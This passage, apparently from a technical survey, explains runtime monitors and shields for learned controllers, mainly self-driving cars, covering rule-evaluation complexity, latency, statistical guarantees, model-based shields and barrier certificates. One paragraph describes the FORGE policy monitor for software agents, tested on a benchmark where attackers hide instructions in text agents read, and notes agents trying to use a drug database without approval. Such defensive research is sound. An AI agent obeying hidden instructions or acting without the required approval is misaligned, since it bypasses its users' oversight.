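| 4 | 10,000 | 2,560,000 | 100,000,000 |

Many conditions need far fewer tests. Suppose a rule's condition is that some vehicle $x$ is behind a vehicle $y$ that is behind a vehicle $z$. With 40 objects, a program can first find every $y$ that is behind something, using 1,600 tests, and then look for an $x$ behind one of those, using another 1,600. The total is 3,200 tests instead of 64,000, because no test involves $x$ and $z$ together.

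Whether $n^k$ counts as fast depends on what can vary. The slides use a distinction the computer scientist Moshe Vardi drew in 1982. *Data complexity* measures how the computation grows with the database when the query is fixed, and *combined complexity* lets both vary. For a monitor, the scene is the database and the rule is the query. Engineers fix the rules before the drive, so $k$ is a constant and the running time is polynomial in the number of objects. The program also needs very little memory, since it only stores which object each loop has reached.

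If the rules are part of the input, evaluating first-order conditions is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly a huge amount of time. Two objects are enough to cause the difficulty. If one is red and the other isn't, a variable that can stand for either acts as a true-or-false statement. A rule of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that for every $z$ …" can then encode any logical puzzle of that form, and checking a rule with 50 variables by nested loops may involve $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) combinations. This would matter for a service that had to evaluate any rule a customer submitted, but it matters little for a traffic code in which most rules have one to three variables.

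### A recursive rule, round by round

Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so the program has to apply them repeatedly until nothing changes. The result is called the fixed point. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the car from joining a queue behind a breakdown:

```
stuck(X) :- broken_down(X).
stuck(X) :- right_behind(X, Y), stuck(Y).
```

In the scene, car A is right behind a broken-down van, and car B is right behind car A. In the next lane, a taxi is right behind a bus.

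| Round | New fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `stuck(van)` | The van has broken down |
| 2 | `stuck(A)` | A is right behind the van |
| 3 | `stuck(B)` | B is right behind A |
| 4 | none | The program stops |

The taxi isn't stuck, because the program never derives `stuck(bus)`.

Krötzsch (2016), in *Database Theory*, explains why such a process always ends. Replacing the variables with actual vehicles in every possible way turns the two rules into 5 + 25 = 30 rules without variables. Each of these can add at most one fact, and every round but the last adds at least one, so there can be at most 31 rounds. (Here the limit is six, since only five vehicles can be stuck.)

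The earlier rule for finding a way out of road works has three variables, so with 40 lanes it has 64,000 versions with a specific lane in place of each variable. No shortest route has more than 40 links, so the program finishes within 41 rounds. Checking every version in every round would take about 2.6 million tests. A better program combines only the facts that were new in the last round with the links between lanes, and needs about 64,000 tests in total.

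For fixed rules, the cost is again polynomial. When the rules can vary, Datalog is ExpTime-complete, as Krötzsch (2015) shows in *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages*. A relation with 30 arguments can hold $2^{30}$ facts even if there are only two objects, and a malicious or careless author could write rules that step through all of them like a binary counter. It is proven that no general polynomial-time method exists for Datalog with varying rules, whereas the same claim about satisfiability remains unproven.

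Ordinary Datalog rules run quickly. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE, their monitor for software agents, on an airline's customer-service rules. With 32 agents working at once, the median decision took 0.19 ms on the server and 0.72 ms measured at the agent. When they replayed recorded requests, FORGE handled about 24,000 decisions per second. It takes its facts directly from program events such as "the agent called this tool", so it doesn't interpret images.

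### Rules with memory

A rule such as "stop before passing a stop sign" depends on earlier steps. The automaton's current state summarises everything relevant from those steps, so once the features are known, each update is a single table lookup. The time this takes doesn't increase with the length of the drive.

The table can be large. SGSM's automata had from 2 to $N+1$ states, where $N$ is the number of samples in the rule's time limit. The rule "Stay out of the opposing lane" needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violation". The automaton for the rule against straddling lanes has to count consecutive samples, so a 15-second limit requires 31 states at two samples a second and 301 at twenty.

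Other rules need much larger automata. Suppose a car may change lanes only if its indicator was on exactly 20 samples earlier. The automaton needs a different state for each on/off pattern of the last 20 samples, which makes $2^{20}$, or about a million, states. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The compiler builds the automaton before the drive, and programmers can sometimes avoid building it. Here they could store the last 20 readings in 20 bits instead.

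### Milliseconds and metres

In the SGSM study, building a scene graph took 288 ms on average, and evaluating all 15 rule versions took 67 ms. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers about 3.6 m in that time. At 30 m/s it covers 10.7 m, more than the maximum distance at which the van rule applies. If the monitor samples twice a second, it can't capture a violation that begins just after one sample until the next, half a second later. In that worst case, a car at 10 m/s travels about 8.6 m before the check finishes.

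The 288 ms didn't include any perception, since SGSM read the positions of objects from the simulator. M4PC works from camera images, and Toledo breaks down the time for one check:

| Stage | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD finds objects and lanes in the images | 787 ms | 93.9% |
| Ordinary code builds the scene graph | 50 ms | 6.0% |
| The monitor evaluates the rules and corrects the command | 1.4 ms | 0.2% |
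| **Total** | **838 ms** | |

Making the rules ten times as fast would therefore achieve almost nothing. M4PC can complete at most 1.19 checks per second, while TCP issues 83 commands per second and InterFuser 50. The monitor updates its information about the surroundings only about once every 70 TCP commands.

One remedy would be to check the two halves of a rule separately. The precondition needs the slow scene graph, but testing a command against the allowed set takes only a comparison or two, so a monitor could keep the latest allowed set and test all 83 commands per second against it. Because that set would describe a scene between 0.8 and 1.7 seconds old, this would work better for lane rules than for rules about a pedestrian stepping into the road.

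Vision-language models are slower still. In Toledo's comparison of scene-graph generators on real photographs, the most accurate was a fine-tuned version of LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model. It reached an F1 score of 0.93 when given hand-checked boxes around the objects, but took 5.42 seconds per image. The fastest, RoadScene2Vec, took 0.05 seconds and scored 0.27. Part of LLaVA's time came from answering six yes-or-no questions about each object, so a crowded street takes longer than an empty one.

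Such delays are acceptable for recorded drives. Toledo used the slow model to check three simple braking rules on 199 recorded sequences, and the monitor found 27 of 34 violations and raised 4 false alarms. Processing the 39,000 images at 5.42 seconds each would take about 59 hours on one machine.

### Checking half as often

Toledo also tested how much the checking rate matters. M4PC's main experiments used two checks per second, which it can't manage in real time. They were possible because the simulator stops its clock while the monitor computes. Toledo repeated them at one check per second, close to the rate M4PC can sustain, again with 50 drives per setting. The table gives average incidents per route, except for the driving score, where higher is better:

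| System | Measure | Without M4PC | 2 checks per second | 1 check per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Stop-sign infractions | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| TCP | Collisions with vehicles | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TCP | Driving score | 76.9 | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| InterFuser | Collisions with vehicles | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| InterFuser | Collisions with pedestrians | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| InterFuser | Red-light infractions | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
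| InterFuser | Driving score | 59.4 | 67.8 | 64.1 |

At the lower rate, M4PC lost most of its effect on TCP's stop-sign infractions. Toledo explains that the monitor detects the junction later, leaving the car too little time to stop. A simple calculation supports this. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs $10^2/(2 \times 8) = 6.25$ m to stop. The rule applies from 10 m before the stop sign, so the first check has to come within the first 3.75 m. With two checks per second, the car travels 5 m between checks, and the first check comes early enough 75% of the time. With one check per second, the car travels 10 m between checks, and the chance falls to 37.5%.

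Toledo concludes that M4PC still provides a safety benefit at one check per second. For TCP this is doubtful. The fall in stop-sign infractions from 1.10 to 0.84 is only about 1.1 standard errors if one treats the drives as independent, and the driving score was lower than without M4PC. The fall in InterFuser's pedestrian collisions is more encouraging, at about 1.7 standard errors. (Toledo's dissertation gives better results for InterFuser at two checks per second than the paper on M4PC, with 0.40 vehicle collisions per route instead of 0.54, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.)

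A real car would probably do worse than the table suggests. If the clock also stopped during the slower test, each correction took effect immediately. On a road, the check would finish 0.84 seconds after the image, when the car in the example would have travelled 8.4 m of its 10 m. It could not stop in time even if the check had begun at the best possible moment.

### When the rules take longer than the perception

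With SceneFlow, the language that follows individual vehicles over time, checking the logic can take more computation than perception, because the copies of each rule's automaton multiply as the car meets more objects. *Scene Flow Specifications* considers a rule with three symbols on 33 recordings, each with up to 3,583 steps and 813 objects. It estimates that a simple program would need about $10^{28000}$ copies, and reports that the optimised one used about $10^8$.

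The first number is far too high. The formula behind it multiplies the choices available at different steps, while the paper's definition of the language adds them. In the earlier lane-change example, the symbol could stand for either of two vehicles or remain unassigned, which makes three choices at each of two steps. Adding gives six copies, the number the paper itself lists for this example, while multiplying gives nine. With addition, no recording could require more than

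$$(3{,}583 \times 814)^3 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{19}$$

copies. That is still far beyond any computer in a car, so the optimisations are essential.

The first is to give each symbol a type, so that a symbol for a vehicle never stands for a lane. Engineers can also restrict a symbol to objects visible when the copy starts. The second, lazy binding, leaves a symbol unassigned until its value would affect what the automaton does. One copy represents many up to that point, and then the program splits it. Finally, copies share the results of identical queries. If 50 copies depend on whether a certain van is at a certain junction, the program looks this up once.

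The researchers then timed 12 rule versions, looking only for violations by the monitored car:

| | One rule after another | All rules in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of steps finished within | 0.45 s | 0.21 s |
| Steps that took over 0.5 s | 4.12% | 0.37% |
| Slowest step | 18.31 s | 13.46 s |

*Scene Flow Specifications* calculates the parallel time for each step as the time taken by the slowest rule. It calls the program suitable for real-time use because 99.63% of steps met the half-second limit in parallel. But these times exclude building the scene graph. If that took another 288 ms, as in SGSM, the 95% figure in parallel would rise to about 0.5 s, right at the limit, and the figure for running the rules in turn would be well over it.

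The time also depends on the number of objects, so delays are most likely at busy junctions, where the rules on giving way matter most. During a step of 13 seconds, the monitor would fall behind by about 27 samples. It could abandon unfinished checks at the deadline, but might then miss violations. *Scene Flow Specifications* suggests checking the vehicles nearest the junction first, which would probably miss few violations. Rewriting the Python program in a faster language would also help, but checking time would still grow with the number of objects.

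Searching for patterns in a scene graph can cause similar trouble. *Abstract Scene Graphs* expresses a requirement as a graph and compares it with the graph of the current scene, but acknowledges that run-time use will require a different comparison method.

Perception takes most of the computation when rules concern single moments and a few objects, as in M4PC, but evaluating the logic can take more when rules follow several objects through a crowded scene. REGUARD's rules need very little computation because they compare a few measurements with fixed thresholds and don't search over objects.

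### People's time

The work of writing rules is harder to quantify. For the Virginia code, the SceneFlow researchers had to go through the whole chapter on traffic and choose distances and times that the law leaves unspecified. Templates save some of this work. SceneFlow's template for giving way has one slot for what gives a vehicle priority and another for where the other vehicle must wait. The researchers used it for vehicles that arrive first, vehicles approaching from the right and emergency vehicles.

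Palumbo and colleagues translated customer-service policies with hundreds of lines of ordinary-language constraints into Datalog. A language model can draft such a translation, but someone then has to compare it with the source, as with LabGuard's rules. Automatic analysis can help by finding contradictions and redundant rules, but it can miss some when rules are recursive.

Rules that are quick to write can prevent useful work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that software agents read. The stricter policy blocks consequential actions whenever the agent has untrusted text in its context. The more detailed one checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. Both cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to below 1%, but agents completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the strict policy,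 compared with 62.5% under the detailed one and 83.7% without either policy.

Blocked actions also take time. In a medical research system, Palumbo and colleagues required agents to get approval before consulting a drug database. The average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because agents tried to consult the database without approval, were refused, asked for approval and tried again.

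For driving, a new rule takes little work if it uses existing features, but can take a great deal if it needs a new one. Changing the van rule from 10 to 12 metres takes a minute or two if the scene graph stores distances. Adding a lane feature to Toledo's vision-language model would mean labelling lanes in the training images and fine-tuning the model again. The first fine-tuning took up to 72 hours on eight graphics processors.

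## What a run without alarms guarantees

Suppose a car has driven for a year without an alarm, and its monitor read every feature correctly and finished every check on time. That is good evidence that the controller satisfied the rules on those drives. It is much weaker evidence that the car is safe, because the car may not have met the situations it handles badly, and the rules may permit a crash. Some requirements can't be violated in any finite time, so the monitor can't raise an alarm for them. When an alarm is raised, it may come too late, or the correction may cause new problems.

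### Only the visited states

A monitor checks the states the car actually reaches. To draw conclusions about future drives, one needs statistics. Let $p$ be the probability that a drive contains a violation. If drives are independent, the chance of $N$ drives without one is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 300 drives without a violation, we can be 95% confident that violations occur in at most 1% of such drives. Lowering this bound to one in a million would require three million drives without a violation.

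The bound applies only to drives like those in the record, so 300 summer drives are weak evidence about driving in snow. The 600 steps of a single drive don't count as 600 independent trials. The count starts again when engineers retrain the network. If the monitor detects only a fraction $q$ of violations, the bound weakens to $3/(qN)$. For the slow vision-language model that found 27 of 34 braking violations, the bound would be about $3.8/N$.

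A rule that rarely applies gets little support from a long record. If only 40 of 1,000 clean drives included a stopped vehicle, the bound for drives that include one is $3/40 = 7.5\%$, compared with 0.3% for all drives.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that a controller can pass testing and still behave unsafely. They trained more than 250 controllers to steer a simulated robot to a target, picked the five best, and ran 100 random trials, in which none of the five had a collision. For each of the five, a verifier then found inputs that would make the controller steer into a wall.

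The two findings don't conflict. In another measurement, the same five controllers had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are percentages of trials, even the worst controller had a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. The verifier's result doesn't show how often the robot would reach the bad inputs.

### Obeying every rule and still crashing

The van rule permits a crash if the car brakes too gently, but braking hard doesn't solve the problem. Take the rule "brake within 10 m of a stopped vehicle", and suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s², which is firm braking. From a speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2 \times 5)$ metres to stop:

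| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result if the car starts braking at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | stops just in time |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | hits the vehicle at 11.2 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | hits the vehicle at 17.3 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | hits the vehicle at 28.3 m/s |

At 20 m/s, the car obeys the rule at every step and loses very little speed before the crash. The rule is sufficient only up to $\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 10} = 10$ m/s.

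A better rule would keep the car out of every state from which a crash has become unavoidable. Let $W$ be the set of states from which safety can still be kept. It is the largest set with these two properties:

- No state in $W$ is itself unsafe.
- From every state in $W$, at least one action leads to another state in $W$, whatever the environment does.

For a car at distance $d$ from a stationary vehicle, $W$ contains the states with $d \ge v^2/10$. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and keeps each action for half a second. Whether an action is acceptable then depends on where the car would be afterwards:

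| Action | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance then needed to stop | Smallest acceptable distance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.4 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.6 m | 40 m |
| Coast | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 10.4 m | 21.5 m/s | 46.2 m | 56.6 m |

A monitor with these limits still checks one state-action pair at a time, but such checks can establish a closed-loop property. If the run starts in $W$ and every action keeps the car in $W$, the car never hits the vehicle ahead, however long the run lasts. This guarantee requires that someone has worked out $W$ and that the brakes and the vehicle ahead behave as assumed.

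Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, study a similar problem in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They call an action a "safe dead end" if it passes a local safety check but leaves no chance of finishing the task safely. To define this, they consider the probability

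$$Z(h, a) = P(\text{the robot completes the task safely} \mid \text{history } h, \text{ action } a)$$

where the same controller chooses all the later actions. (Their full definition also weights each future by its reward and cost.) A safe dead end has $Z = 0$. This differs from leaving $W$ in two ways. Another controller might still be able to finish from the same state. And a robot that stands still for ever may stay in $W$, but it will never complete its task.

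Calculating $Z$ during operation is impractical, so Nguyen and colleagues built an approximation called VICS-G. It intervenes mainly when the controller is about to repeat an action that has just failed or led to a collision. It then ranks up to 13 candidate actions by the controller's preference, the predicted safety of the next move, and a score based on recent events, which is used in place of calculating the remaining futures.

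In six simulated household settings, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept the task completion rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original controller's. A method that accounted only for the safety of the next move reduced the safety cost by 36% to 88%, but its task completion rate was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points lower.

The evidence for the score itself is mixed. In the setting with the 57.5% reduction, a matched comparison found more violations and fewer completed tasks with the score than without it, so most of the benefit there probably came from intervening after failures. Simulating the future directly helped a little. When the robot could simulate four continuations of each candidate action at one early step, it completed 30.2% of its tasks without a safety violation, up from 27.9%, a difference of four episodes out of 172.

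### Requirements that no finite run can break

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition of a safety property, which is a requirement whose violations all show up after finitely many steps. For example, "the car never hits anything" is a safety property, because a single collision violates it permanently. "The car eventually reaches its goal" is not one, because a car that has been stuck for three hours may still arrive.

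Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, make the same point about stability, the requirement that a system get closer and closer to a goal. A monitor observes only a finite sequence of states, and any such sequence could be the beginning of a run that meets this requirement.

What a finite run can establish depends on the form of the requirement:

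| Requirement | Can a finite run show that it is broken? | Can a finite run show that it is met? |
|---|---|---|
| The car never hits anything | yes | no |
| The car eventually reaches its goal | no | yes |
| The car reaches its goal within 10 minutes | yes | yes |
| The robot returns to its charger again and again, for ever | no | no |

A monitor with only safety rules raises no alarm if the car stays parked. This matters in practice because shields tend to make controllers more cautious. For example, M4PC kept InterFuser waiting behind an obstacle, and standing still broke none of the rules.

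Engineers can replace "eventually" with a deadline, but heavy traffic will then cause false alarms. They can also monitor a measure of progress, such as a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and must keep decreasing until the car reaches the goal. The monitor can report any increase immediately. Such an alarm means that the measure was wrong for this run, and the car may still arrive. For example, the straight-line distance to the goal increases whenever the road bends away from it.

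### Late alarms and unfamiliar states

Yu and colleagues criticise simple monitors for reporting a violation only after it has happened. For example, a car heading for a wall at high speed has not yet broken the rule "do not touch the wall", even though the crash is predictable. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) finds the same weakness in older methods that correct a system only when its behaviour would start to break the specification. Under the 10-metre rule, a car at 20 m/s gets its first possible alarm half a second before the crash and 30 metres too late. Any delay in checking makes the alarm even later.

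A shield's corrections can have side effects. A controller learns mostly from situations created by its own actions or by those of the drivers it imitates. If a shield stops the car halfway through a turn, the controller may have no experience of being stopped there, and its next command may be poor. Neufeld's Pac-Man player was trained without a shield and won far fewer games when it played with one.

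Training the controller together with the shield reduces this problem but makes the controller dependent on the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to handle an action that the shield replaces. The training program can penalise the rejected action, or it can give that action the reward for the replacement. With the second method, training does not discourage unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. With either method, the finished controller may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

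The danger of an unfamiliar state depends on how engineers built the shield. A shield that keeps the car in $W$ also checks every later command, so a controller that handles the state poorly may drive badly but can't cause a crash that the model covers. A shield with hand-written rules, such as M4PC, doesn't guarantee this.

### Shields computed from a model

Alshiekh and colleagues compute $W$ automatically, before the controller starts work:

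1. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, and a program turns it into an automaton.
2. They describe the environment with another automaton. It can be coarse, but it has to allow everything that the real environment might do.
3. A program combines the two into a game. In each round, the environment chooses what happens and the controller chooses an action. The program discards every state that breaks the requirement, and then every state from which the environment can force the game into a discarded one. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining states form $W$.
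4. During operation, the shield accepts any action that leads to a state in $W$ and replaces any other.

One example is a tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, while 0 to 1 litres flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. A rule to close the valve at 99 litres would come too late if the valve had only just opened.

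The guarantee holds for runs of any length and for any controller, including one that acts at random. The shield also interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model.

The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything that happens and the measurements are correct. Suppose the car in the braking example overestimates distances by 5 m. At a true distance of 45 m, it measures 50 m and may coast for another half second. It then has 35 m left but needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 7 m/s.

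In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so a quarter turn took it about 23 pixels forward. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds. The car never crashed with the shield, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training. The simulated world was very simple, with four numbers for the car's state and walls that didn't move. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but consider it unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the environment.

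A shield can be a very short program. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present a method called Aegis, which produced this shield for a quadcopter with tilt angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$:

$$\kappa = -0.48\,\eta - 1.29\,\omega, \qquad \text{if } |c - \kappa| > 0.59, \text{ replace the command } c \text{ with } \kappa$$

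The formula for $\kappa$ is a simple backup controller that a program has verified to be safe for a model of the quadcopter. If $\eta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 0.2$, then $\kappa \approx -0.50$. A command of +0.3 differs from this by 0.8, so the shield replaces it. In tests on eight control systems, such shields corrected every unsafe command. They also replace some safe commands, because a command can differ greatly from $\kappa$ and still be safe.

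### Running the shield only where proof failed

Corsi and colleagues found that most of the actions a full shield checks are already safe. In their Particle World task, where a robot moves across a flat field with obstacles, the shield overrode only 5% to 11% of the actions. But it had to check all of them, and an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without a shield.

Their remedy, verification-guided shielding, is to prove as much as possible about the network in advance and shield the rest:

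1. A sampling program divides the input space into regions and estimates which of them are safe.
2. The verifier Marabou tries to prove that the network behaves correctly in each region that looks safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
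4. During operation, the controller acts alone in the proved regions, and the shield checks every action elsewhere.

The combination keeps the guarantee of a full shield. In Particle World, the shield was active for only 29% to 45% of steps, and computing time fell to 13 to 22 times that of the unshielded controller. The proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per controller.

In another task, where a robot navigates using local sensors, the shield was active between 1% and 62% of the time, depending on the controller. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs for this task to save time, so these results are based only on sampling.

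Like an ordinary shield, the method needs a model of the environment and a requirement written in logic. The safety of a whole run still depends on whether that requirement is strict enough to keep the robot in $W$. With the 10-metre braking rule, a car travelling at 20 m/s could crash without the shield ever switching on during the drive.

### Checking the model too

ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed, checks during operation whether the real system still behaves like the model in the proof. It starts from a proof of the form

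$$A \;\rightarrow\; [\alpha]\,P$$

If condition $A$ holds at the start, then $P$ holds after every possible run of the model $\alpha$. The model describes the actions the controller may choose and their physical effects. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains how this guarantee carries over from the model to the real car. The monitor takes two measured states and tests whether $\alpha$ could have led from the earlier to the later. If so, and the earlier state satisfies $A$, then the later state satisfies $P$.

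Suppose, in the model, the brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s². After a tenth of a second of braking from 20 m/s, the speed should be at most 19.5 m/s. If the sensors measure 19.8 m/s, the brakes are slowing the car by only 2 m/s², perhaps because the road is icy. The monitor raises an alarm even though the controller has chosen the right action and the car may still be far from the vehicle ahead. An ordinary shield that assumes its model is correct would not respond to the discrepancy.

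ModelPlex can also check the controller's choice before the car carries it out and switch to a verified fallback if the choice is unsafe. These checks need little computation. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that the difficult reasoning is done in advance, leaving formulas that a computer can evaluate directly from measurements.

The proof applies to the real system as long as the monitor accepts every step. When the model fails, the guarantee ends. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state sensors can only partly observe. It describes the alarm as coming at the earliest possible moment, so that a fallback could still recover *in the model*. On an icy road, the alarm may still come too late, because a car travelling at 19.8 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 98 m to stop, while the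 fallback may have been designed for a stopping distance of 40 m.

The method has worked outside simulation. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generated a verified controller and monitors from a proved model and tested them on commodity robot hardware. They also used one theorem prover to check another, so engineers have to trust less software.

Mitsch also describes using ModelPlex before deployment, when a verifier can try to prove that the neural network satisfies the ModelPlex formula for every input. The formula comes from a proof about the controller and its environment together, so proving that the network satisfies it at each step gives a closed-loop guarantee for runs of unlimited length. If the verifier finds regions where the network fails, the run-time monitor can cover those regions.

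### Checking a certificate a few seconds ahead

A barrier certificate describes a safe set with a single function $B$. In one common version, $B$ is at least zero in every initial state and negative in every unsafe state, and it must not fall too quickly:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} + B \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{wherever } B \ge 0$$

The closer $B$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², $B$ can be $d - v^2/10$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s and 50 m, $B$ is 10. Coasting makes $B$ fall by 20 per second, which breaks the condition because $-20 + 10$ is negative. Braking at 5 m/s² keeps $B$ constant, so the condition holds.

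For complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network to serve as $B$, and then someone has to prove that it meets the conditions. Doing this for the whole state space becomes exponentially harder as the number of state variables grows. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the part of the space that the system could reach soon:

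1. From the current state, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. It needs limits on the possible actions, but no access to the controller.
2. If this region contains no unsafe state, the monitor accepts the step.
3. Otherwise, it looks for the boundary where $B = 0$. There, it checks the conditions on each piece of the region in which the ReLU network behaves like a single linear formula.
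4. If a piece fails, the monitor raises an alarm, and a fail-safe can take over.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that if the monitor has raised no alarm, the certificate's conditions will hold along the run for a chosen time $h$. The proof assumes that the calculated region contains all reachable states, that the verifier is correct, and that each check finishes before the next observation. To allow for the time a check takes, the monitor looks ahead by $h$ plus two observation intervals.

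One test of the monitor used a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a new action every 0.1 seconds. A check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. For one certificate network with eight layers of 16 units, a conventional verifier had found no answer after two hours. The monitor found violations of the certificate's conditions in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

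Many of those 164 alarms may have been for states the satellite would never have entered, because the calculated region grows with the time covered. A shorter horizon causes fewer alarms but gives the fail-safe less time to act. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the system is already close to leaving the safe set, the fail-safe may not act in time.

Monitoring a certificate can also produce training data. Yu and colleagues collected states in which a simulated delivery drone violated either the safety requirement or a condition of its certificate, and retrained the drone's controller and certificate on them. The drone then spent 99.1% of the time outside unsafe states, up from 94.0%. Retraining only on violations of the safety requirement achieved 96.6%. The retrained certificate still violated the condition on how fast $B$ may fall about 9% of the time, so it did not prove the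 drone safe, and Yu and colleagues offer no guarantee for the repaired controller.

### Checking a certificate without a model

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the certificate statistically, without the model. They consider systems with random disturbances and use a barrier function with the opposite sign. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If such a function starts at 0.05, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 5%, so the system stays safe with at least 95% probability.

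If wear or a change in the environment has invalidated the certificate, $B$ may start to drift upwards. The monitor looks for this drift by placing imaginary bets on it. It starts with a stake of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t)\big)$$

The monitor must choose $\lambda_t$, which determines the size of the bet, before it observes the change in $B$. It raises an alarm when $M$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\lambda_t = 1/B_t$, the alarm occurs when $B$ has risen to ten times its initial value. Cao and colleagues mostly use bets that adapt to recent changes in $B$.

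This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Cao and colleagues state that a system can move towards an unsafe region without an alarm if its behaviour stays statistically consistent with the certificate. Conversely, in one simulated system with an added disturbance, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, although none of them left the safe region.

The monitor was still useful on a simulated robot arm. Cao and colleagues introduced faults into a vision-language-action model, for example by rotating its movement commands or pushing the arm with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. When an alarm made the arm stop and lock its joints, it left the workspace in 19. The arm completed 6.7% of its tasks without the stop and 5.6% with it.

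This test used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The arm left the workspace in 19 runs with the lower threshold, compared with 40 with the ordinary one. Even with the lower threshold, some faults carried the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.
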